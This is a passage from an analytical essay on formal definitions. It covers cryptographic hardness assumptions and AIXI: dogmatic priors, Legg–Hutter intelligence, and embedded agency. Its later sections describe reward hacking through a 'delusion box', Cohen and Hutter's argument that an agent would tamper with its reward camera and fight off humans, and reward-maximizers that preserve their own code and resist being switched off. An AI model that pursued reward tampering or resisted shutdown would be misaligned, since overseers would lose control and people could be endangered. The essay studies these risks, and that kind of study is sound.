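We can distinguish the two failures by checking whether the broken scheme still meets the definition. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is still semantically secure after the attack that turns 24 into 67, so the definition was too weak for that use. If someone learned to recognise squares quickly, the scheme would no longer be semantically secure, and the definition would correctly exclude it. A false hardness assumption is a mismatch of model, although the mistake is about mathematics rather than the physical world.

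In 2026, AI began to put much more pressure on these assumptions. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Anthropic researchers had used an AI model to find two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

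On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lay "in the underlying mathematics" and had always existed. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

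This description points to a problem with hardness assumptions rather than with security definitions or software. But without the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell which assumptions are involved, how badly they fail, or which security proofs relied on them. OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Surviving such attempts is the usual evidence for a hardness assumption, and the strength of that evidence depends on how capable the people and machines making them have been.

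The planned remedy replaces the mathematics and keeps the definition. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on secret keys, uses different mathematics from RSA, but its designers still aimed for security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack.

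## AIXI and the choice of universal machine

Cryptographers define security by stating what an attacker can do and what counts as winning. Intelligence is harder to define this way, because an intelligent agent should cope with situations nobody has listed. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an exact definition of intelligence. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every world that a program could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

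In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains why AI needed a definition. He notes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could try every line of play, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody has stated the problem exactly. He offered AIXI as a mathematical statement of the whole problem of AI, called it parameter-free, and argued that it was the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible". But the definition still requires a free choice of universal machine, which determines which programs count as short.

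### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose you have seen ten zeros and want to predict the next bit. The sequence might be all zeros, or it might switch to ones after the tenth bit. Both hypotheses fit the data, but most people prefer the first because it is simpler. Solomonoff made this preference exact by treating each hypothesis as a program that prints the sequence.

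Measuring the length of a program requires a universal machine, a Turing machine that can run any program and plays the role of a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A list of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list prints it.

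The universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)).

The sum leaves out any program that consists of another program in the sum plus extra bits at the end. *M*(*x*) is roughly the probability that the machine would print *x* if its input were coin flips instead of a program.

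To predict the next bit, one discards the programs that disagree with the data and compares the weights of the rest. Suppose the data so far are all zeros, the program for endless zeros takes 10 bits, and a program that switches to ones at the next bit takes 16. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight. If these were the only hypotheses, the chance that the next bit is a zero would be 64/65, or about 98.5%.

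### Why predictors can use any machine

The program lengths in this example depend on the machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one, on which the switching sequence has the shorter program. If the two lengths are swapped, the chance of another zero falls to 1.5%. But a zero as the eleventh bit rules out the switching program, and the two machines then make the same prediction.

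The invariance theorem extends this to all universal machines. Because a universal machine *U* can run any program, it can also run a translator for programs written for another machine *V*. Let *c* be the length of the translator. Then for every string *x*,

*K*_U(*x*) ≤ *K*_V(*x*) + *c*  and  *M*_U(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*c*) *M*_V(*x*).

A standard way to score a predictor is by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. The total loss on a string *x* is −log₂ *M*(*x*), so a predictor using *U* has a total loss at most *c* bits higher than one using *V*, however long the string is. If *c* is 1,000, the extra loss over a million bits averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction. If a program generates the sequence, changing the machine also changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by only a constant.

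According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), this theorem led researchers in algorithmic information theory to regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and to prove only theorems that hold for every choice. But the constant can be enormous. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the bounds on error are finite but can be arbitrarily large. On a machine that needs a billion-bit program for a simple sequence, the theorem would allow about a billion mistakes. Even so, every choice of machine gives a predictor that eventually learns any computable pattern.

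### From prediction to action

AIXI has to act as well as predict. In each cycle it chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is now a program that takes in actions and produces percepts, possibly at random. AIXI itself stands outside the environment. Its prior expectation of the percepts *e*, given the actions *a*, is the mixture

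ξ(*e* | *a*) = Σ *w*(ν) ν(*e* | *a*),  with *w*(ν) = 2^(−*K*(ν)).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν (strictly, a slightly larger class), and ν(*e* | *a*) is the probability that ν produces those percepts in response to those actions. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule: it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that percept under that environment, then rescales the weights. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under ξ, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite.

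In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to score any agent. They collected definitions of intelligence from many fields and condensed them into one informal statement, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ *w*(ν) *V*(π, ν),

where *V*(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum is simply the expected reward of π under ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. It describes AIXI's optimality carefully: other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

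Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He further proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it acts. Both results hold for every universal machine, so the choice might seem as harmless for an agent as for a predictor.

### Obedience that never tests the threat

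In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike showed that the choice of universal machine can be harmful. They start with any computable policy π, even one as foolish as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, the environment gives zero reward forever, an outcome they call hell. Because π is computable, this environment is one of the hypotheses that AIXI must consider, and some universal machines give it a very short program.

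Leike and Hutter combine the two hypotheses into a new universal mixture that contains ½ of the punishing environment and ε/2 of ξ, for any small number ε. They call it the dogmatic prior. Relative to each other, the punishing environment has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, these are 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990 and 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099. AIXI then reasons as follows:

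1. As long as it obeys π, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so no observation changes their weights. After a million steps, the threat of hell still has a weight of 0.990.
2. If it disobeys, it gets nothing under the punishing hypothesis and at most 1 under the ordinary one. Disobeying is therefore worth at most 0.0099.
3. Obeying is worth the same under both hypotheses. If the ordinary mixture values π at more than 0.01, AIXI obeys.

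AIXI could test the threat by disobeying once, but it never does. The threat implies zero reward immediately, so any positive reward would refute it. Cohen and colleagues used a similar construction against imitators, in which two hypotheses agree until some event happens, but here the agent itself keeps the event from happening.

Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake, and the policy π gets exactly one bit in three right. With a dogmatic prior built around π, AIXI also gets one third of the bits right, while coin flipping would get half. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

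Leike and Hutter calculate that for ε = 0.01 the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. By the invariance theorem, switching to the bad machine would add at most about 7 bits to a predictor's total log loss. An agent that made the same switch could lose almost all the reward available to it, because it sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

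AIXI can also fail without any threat. Suppose it cares about only one step and has two possible actions. Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every ordinary program comes in two versions of equal length, one normal and one with the actions swapped. The first action gets the same reward in one version as the second gets in the other, so both actions have the same expected reward. The same construction works for any fixed lifetime of *m* steps, on a machine with no programs of *m* bits or fewer. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

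In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extended the attack to AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs only policies that come with a formal proof that they don't overstate their own value. Leike's universal machine works like an ordinary one, except that it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine always gives the ordinary output. But a proof that a policy doesn't overstate its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl approves no policies.

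### Scores that any policy can win

The dogmatic prior also undermines Legg–Hutter intelligence. If AIXI and the evaluator use different universal machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This happens when AIXI has a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that does badly on the evaluator's measure.

An evaluator can just as easily keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure's universal machine so that AIXI scores badly. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The evaluator can choose a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.99. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, the evaluator can choose a machine that brings its score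 arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy *A* is Pareto optimal if no policy *B* does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If *B* does better than *A* somewhere, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses *A*'s action and 0 forever otherwise. *A* does better than *B* there. This environment is computable even if *A* is not, because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action. AIXI is Pareto optimal, as Hutter proved, but so is a policy that does nothing.

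### Making the agent explore

AIXI does badly in these examples because it stops exploring, and this can happen with any universal machine. Laurent Orseau had already proved that, whatever its prior, AIXI fails to approach the best possible performance in some computable environments. It eventually keeps to its current strategy because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. If an action it neglects later starts to give twice as much reward, AIXI will not detect the change. Even a perfect choice of universal machine would therefore not make AIXI optimal in every computable environment.

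One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero if the period it plans over grows more slowly than its age.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of this method also tends to zero in every environment in the class. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, each draw has about a 1% chance of picking a hypothesis without the threat. After 500 draws, there is a more than 99% chance that the agent has acted on at least one such hypothesis. If disobeying is the best policy under that hypothesis, the agent disobeys and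 finds out whether the threat was real.

If the threat was real, the agent is now in hell. Thompson sampling still counts as optimal in the long run, because every policy is equally worthless there, so the agent's shortfall is zero. Leike and Hutter acknowledge this weakness, and add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A stricter standard would compare the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have received from the start. But if one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent punishment, and nothing shows which is which, no policy can do well by that standard in both worlds. Leike proved that Thompson sampling meets the stricter standard when the agent can recover from its mistakes, given some conditions on discounting.

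Even when exploration is safe, it can be wasteful. In an example adapted from Leike, an agent has 1,000 pulls on a row of 1,001 levers. The first lever always pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. AIXI with equal weights on the possibilities pulls the first lever every time and loses 1 in total compared with someone who knew the best lever. Thompson sampling keeps trying new levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 500. The extra exploration provides a guarantee that does not depend on the prior, but it can sacrifice a lot of reward when the prior is reasonable.

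### Looking for a natural machine

Defenders of AIXI can reply that caution is sensible for an agent that expects disaster. They can add that any universal machine encodes some knowledge of the world, and that no choice is perfectly neutral. They can also argue that people could correct a bad prior by giving the agent records of other behaviour. A record of someone disobeying π and coming to no harm would refute the threat. Leike's account supports part of this reply, since a Bayesian agent can learn to act well from a history that contains enough exploration, even if it would not have explored that much itself.

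This is a good defence of AIXI as a description of rational action given certain beliefs, but it means giving up Hutter's claim that AIXI is unbiased and has no parameters. The records don't fully solve the problem either, because Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to any computable policy, including one that copies the records and then does nothing. A dogmatic prior can therefore make the agent expect a punishment that begins only after the records end.

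The machines in the proofs look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define it from the relationships between the machines. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with shorter translators making a move more likely, and looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines were most central, but no such distribution exists.

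Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the reference machine. The rule would also allow some dogmatic priors. The translator into the bad machine takes about 7 bits when ε = 0.01, and the length of the translator back depends mainly on the complexity of π. If π is "do nothing", both are short.

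Young considers averaging over all universal machines. The average is also a universal prior, and every universal prior is such an average, so one must still choose how much weight to give each machine. Young's version can at least learn from a set of examples by shifting weight towards the machines that predict them well. If a fixed computable process generated the examples, the average excess error tends to zero as their number grows. But this result is about prediction, and the dogmatic prior works by controlling which examples an agent ever sees.

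### What happens when a computer has to do it

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer that computers can approximate the prior. If someone objects that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders answer that different universal priors converge as data accumulates. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both answers.

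His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating at each step which bit the predictor rates more likely and writing down the other one. A program can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance. It therefore gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. The universal prior, which is not computable, gives every computable sequence some weight.

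Two approximations to the universal prior can assign zero probability to different events. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to such a pair, because it requires the two priors to agree about which events have zero probability. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, when this condition fails, at least one of the priors must give some probability to the two moving towards total disagreement on the same evidence. Priors based on a natural machine and a gruesome one might then never come to agree. Allowing only approximations that assign zero probability to the same events would meet the condition, but it would rule out some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to rule out none.

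Neth argues that a physical agent can probably hold and act on only computable probabilities, so the exact prior is not really the agent's own. This is his reply to the possible objection that the approximations are only tools for reporting the exact probabilities, as a rounded decimal reports π. His argument shows that the usual guarantee no longer applies to practical approximations, not that any two of them would diverge. The invariance theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee for an ideal predictor than for any predictor that people could build.

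### When a free parameter is a fault

Other successful definitions also contain arbitrary choices. Turing could have given his machines more symbols or a second tape without changing which functions they compute. Definitions of secure encryption leave the key length open, but they specify how security must improve as the key gets longer, and engineers have reasons for choosing a particular length. A free parameter does no harm if the properties people want hold for every value, or if people know how to set it.

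The universal prior meets the first condition when used for ideal prediction, apart from the size of the constant, but AIXI and Legg–Hutter intelligence do not, and there is no accepted way to choose the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the prior affects AIXI's optimality, citing the dogmatic prior as an example. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. If the machine is left unspecified, the Legg–Hutter definition does not match the concept it was meant to capture, because an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

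The verdict could change if someone named a particular machine, because Legg–Hutter intelligence would then be a single exact measure and people could test whether it ranks agents sensibly. None of the theorems shows that AIXI would be foolish with an ordinary programming language as its machine, though Orseau's result shows that it would still miss opportunities in some environments. The argument for choosing that machine would depend on people's sense of which worlds are simple or likely, the kind of informal judgement that Hutter wanted the mathematics to replace.

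The informal concept may be partly at fault. No agent can do well in every environment, as the two doors show, so "a wide range of environments" means little until someone says how much each one matters. People seldom notice this omission because they have roughly the same world in mind. The formal definition exposed it by requiring a weight for every environment.

These failures come from the choice of universal machine. AIXI is the strongest optimizer imaginable, but it does not cause them by exploiting a loophole in its objective. With a dogmatic prior, it does exactly what the definition requires. Whoever chooses the machine, however, can exploit the definition. A developer who wanted a favourable intelligence score for a particular program could search for a universal machine that gives it one, and Leike and Hutter's theorem guarantees that such a machine exists.

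## AIXI in a world that contains it

AIXI would have another problem even with a sensible universal machine. Its definition places it outside its environment, with only actions and percepts passing between them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating them. A real AI system runs on a computer that other parts of the world can overheat, unplug or reprogram.

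An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what this changes. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. The paper calls agents like Alexei dualistic, and AIXI is its main example. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains an AIXI.

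### What AIXI leaves out of its predictions

AIXI's prior predicts percepts but not AIXI's own actions. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose AIXI plays a game with two buttons, where the right button gives a reward of 0.8 and the wrong one gives nothing. It can also spend a step on a drink that gives a reward of 1 but scrambles its program, so that it presses buttons at random for the next ten steps. AIXI expects to keep pressing the right button after the drink, so it values drinking at 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9. It values eleven ordinary steps at 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so it drinks, and then gets about 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5. It learns nothing from this mistake and would drink again, because the wrong button gave no reward, as it expected, and its hypotheses never predicted which buttons it would press.

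This result depends on AIXI using the record of its past actions. Suppose it instead recalculated, from its percepts alone, which buttons it would have chosen. The right button would then seem to fail often in the ten steps after a drink. Many computable environments behave like that, so AIXI could learn to refuse the drink. The two versions of AIXI act identically as long as nothing interferes with them, and the definition doesn't specify which one it describes.

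### The anvil

The best-known complaint about AIXI's dualism comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Anvil Problem* quotes him as predicting that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot represent an outside event changing its own computation. His reason is correct, but the prediction is an intuition that does not follow from it.

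AIXI can expect dropping an anvil to be disastrous without understanding why. One of its hypotheses is that all reward stops once the anvil falls, which is computable and fairly simple. Suppose AIXI earns 0.9 per step, and the only hypotheses with any weight are that dropping the anvil raises this to 1 forever or cuts it to 0 forever. AIXI drops the anvil only if it gives the first hypothesis more than 90% of the weight. As with the dogmatic prior, a hypothesis that predicts lost reward can permanently keep AIXI from taking an action, and Orseau's result on exploration makes it doubtful that AIXI would try every action once.

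The difficulty is getting the weights right. As Leike and Hutter note, AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. People can't learn from their own experience that an accident is fatal, so they learn it from what happens to others, whose bodies they know are similar to theirs. AIXI could watch anvils crush other computers, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of them. It would have to infer by a looser analogy that its reward will stop. Whether it would do so in time depends on its prior and on what its engineers showed it first.

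### The delusion box

A second example concerns the reward signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends the box a short program that rewrites the environment's output before the agent observes it. An agent that maximizes reward can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever.

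Their argument compares two values. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to there being a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward it would earn without using one. If it relies on the box, it expects at least *P*. If it doesn't, it expects at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that it would earn the maximum in any world with no box. It therefore uses the box once

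*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that earns 0.5 on average needs to be 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau label their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The algebra is sound, but it assumes that the agent has explored enough to become confident about the box. AIXI might never explore that much, for the same reason it might never touch the anvil.

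Changing the agent's aim doesn't always help. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that wants to reach a fixed goal as soon as possible, with each step of delay halving the value of success. If the box can display the signs of success in three steps and real success takes ten, the agent uses the box as soon as it gives the box more than a 1/128 chance of working. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable. Of the four agents they examine, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from faked observations.

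AIXI uses the delusion box because it is defined to maximize the reward signal, whereas its designers wanted it to do the task that the signal was supposed to measure. This mismatch causes the failure, not dualism, because a world with a delusion box is an ordinary computable environment that AIXI can model perfectly well. The embedded setting matters because it lets the agent alter the signal directly, whereas in a chess program no legal move changes how the game is scored.

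### The camera and the piece of paper

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, is likely in any sufficiently advanced agent of this type. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The argument then runs as follows:

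1. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it should consider both explanations plausible.
2. It can find out which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it does this for one step, it risks only one step's reward.
3. The reward matches the paper, which refutes the first explanation.
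4. From then on, the agent works to make the camera see a 1.

Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to endanger people because it can always use more energy to protect the camera, for example from asteroids or from humans who want to interfere.

The argument explicitly rests on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of explanations, it must value information rationally, and it must not be strongly biased against the camera explanation. The test must lose the agent little reward, tampering must be physically possible, and the agent must be able to beat people who try to stop it. AIXI with a dogmatic prior could break the fourth assumption, since it might expect the test to bring eternal punishment. The conclusion might also fail for systems trained with rewards, because they could end up with some other goal, as humans did under evolution. It can't fail this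 way for AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition. A trained system that does well at unfamiliar tasks probably has to work out what earns reward in each of them, which makes it behave more like AIXI.

Bill Hibbard defends a different repair in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. Designers could define utility on the agent's model of the world rather than on its observations. The agent would then gain nothing by covering its camera, because the world in its model would be no better. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, though he adds that an agent with a bad one could come to harm in simpler ways. But designers would also need a formal definition of what people want, written in terms of the model's features, before knowing what kind of model the agent will learn. Demski and Garrabrant list this among their open problems, since an agent may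 discover that its goal refers to things that don't exist in its best account of the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code, because the box supplies full reward as long as the code survives. Such an agent would protect its hardware from damage, so making AIXI aware of its own hardware could also make it harder to switch off.

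### Trouble with self-knowledge

It might seem that AIXI only needs to include itself in its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant show with a proof how this can go wrong for a simple agent that reasons by logic. The agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, takes $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes $10. Consider this sentence:

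*If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0.*

If the sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and take $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because its condition would be false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem says that if you can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, you can prove the sentence. The agent therefore finds a proof if it searches long enough, and takes $5.

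AIXI avoids this problem because it is dualistic. It treats its next action as a free input and does not draw conclusions from the fact that it won't take the $10.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

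Joint AIXI differs from AIXI mainly in treating its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it presses the left button 90% of the time and the next reward is 1. Under the second, it presses left 10% of the time and the next reward is 0. The button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%, so it expects a reward of 0.9. When it considers pressing right, it expects 0.1. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5 either way.

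Wyeth and Hutter then asked whether joint AIXI can leara simple environment that repeats each action back as the next percept. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, which no program can compute, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the correct percepts so far shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's prior always gives them at least some fixed positive probability, because "repeat the action" is one of its hypotheses. The proof relies on an earlier theorem about predicting some bits of a sequence while an adversary chooses the others.

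The failure arises because some programs in the universal prior stop printing, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. It might give 0.3 to a 0 and 0.1 to a 1, leaving 0.6 for the output ending there. Normalising rescales the first two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever actions an adversary chooses. The original version's long-run error was therefore to give too much probability to the history ending, not to the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

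These theorems concern a predictor whose actions an adversary picks, so Wyeth and Hutter did not prove that any version of AIXI drops the anvil. They assumed an adversary because joint AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute to appear among its hypotheses, which left them with no useful guarantee about those choices. They point out that joint AIXI might never produce the bad sequence, and say they don't know whether it would learn to act well in reasonable environments.

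### Oracles that can predict their own users

A more ambitious repair includes the agent in its own set of hypotheses. The obstacle is a version of Putnam's trick, in which a machine can request a prediction of its own behaviour and do the opposite. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this with a "reflective oracle". Any machine may query the oracle about whether some machine, including itself, will output a certain symbol with a probability above *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

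In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) analyze the contrary machine, which does the opposite of what an oracle predicts. The machine queries the oracle on whether it will output A with probability above one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would never output A, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output A. The oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, so the only consistent oracle answers yes half the time, which makes the machine output A half the time.

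If AIXI and its environments can all consult such an oracle, AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and colleagues use this to solve an old problem in game theory, that of finding a large class of strategies that includes a player's best responses when the player is unsure which strategy in the class it faces. They prove that players who use Thompson sampling eventually play almost as well as they could against one another, even if they don't know at first what the rules are or that other players exist.

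Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it can never determine when this has happened. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. But they see a serious limitation in that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves its own program.

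All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people or for separately built machines. There are many reflective oracles, because the definition allows different ways to fill in the missing probability when a machine might run forever without answering. The choice of oracle is therefore another free parameter, much like the choice of universal machine. The oracle itself also remains outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage it.

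### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Hutter and others proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action that looks best, assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts. After a few of the scrambling drinks, it could notice that it tends to press buttons at random after drinking one. It would then value the drink at about 5 instead of 9 and refuse it. It couldn't learn about the anvil this way, because the first try would destroy it.

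The proof that Self-AIXI ends up acting as well as AIXI assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The original work gave no example of a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles, but the proof also needs a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments. Self-AIXI also initially treats its policy and environment as independent, so it has no reason to think that a world containing it might contain similar agents.

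*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, removes that independence. Its agents consider whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, so the theory doesn't need to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary chose them. The prior favours universes whose agents are similar, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

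This changes what the agents do when they meet a copy of themselves. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that is 90% sure its copy will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns more points whatever the other does.

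Agents in this framework provably approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can given its own beliefs. But an agent's beliefs can be wrong about actions it never takes. The framework also still relies on the unlimited computation and the shared oracle.

In 2012, Orseau and Ring described a fully embedded agent, which is just a collection of bits inside the program that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

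### An agent nobody could build

Hutter could reply that AIXI was only ever an idealisation against which to compare real systems. Physicists learn a lot from idealisations such as frictionless planes. A defender could add that people believed for centuries that their souls were separate from their bodies, and still protected their bodies from harm.

Idealisations are safe when what they leave out stops mattering as real systems approach the ideal. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but every calculation that finishes uses only part of it, so a real computer with enough memory gives the same answer. Unlimited computing power may be a similar idealisation for AIXI. AIXI's separation from the world is not a safe idealisation, because a program that gets closer to AIXI's calculations is no closer to being outside the world. It may even get further from what the definition assumes, since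 a more capable program has more ways to reach its own hardware and reward signal. AIXI's definition also lacks the inherited fear of injury and the warnings from others that protected people who believed in souls.

AIXI's optimality theorem is therefore true, but it describes no machine that anyone could build. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can interfere with the agent, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an approximation of AIXI running on a real computer. The anvil problem exposes this mismatch, but it gives the critics' counter-argument only modest support, because no optimizer has found a gap between the definition and the concept. The delusion box is better evidence for the critics, since there the optimizer completely satisfies an exact objective and does none of the work its designers wanted.

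These cases also give defenders of formal definitions some support. Because AIXI is a formula, Wyeth and Hutter could check a failure that others had taken for granted, and they found that a small change to the prior removes it in deterministic worlds. Demski and Garrabrant similarly value AIXI because they feel it lets them understand how an agent outside its environment works, and they want the same understanding of an agent that is part of its environment. But a definition of the best embedded agent would have to specify whether it should cooperate with a copy of itself. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, so the informal idea of a rational choice may not contain an answer for the definition to match.

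## The universal prior and the argument that it is malign

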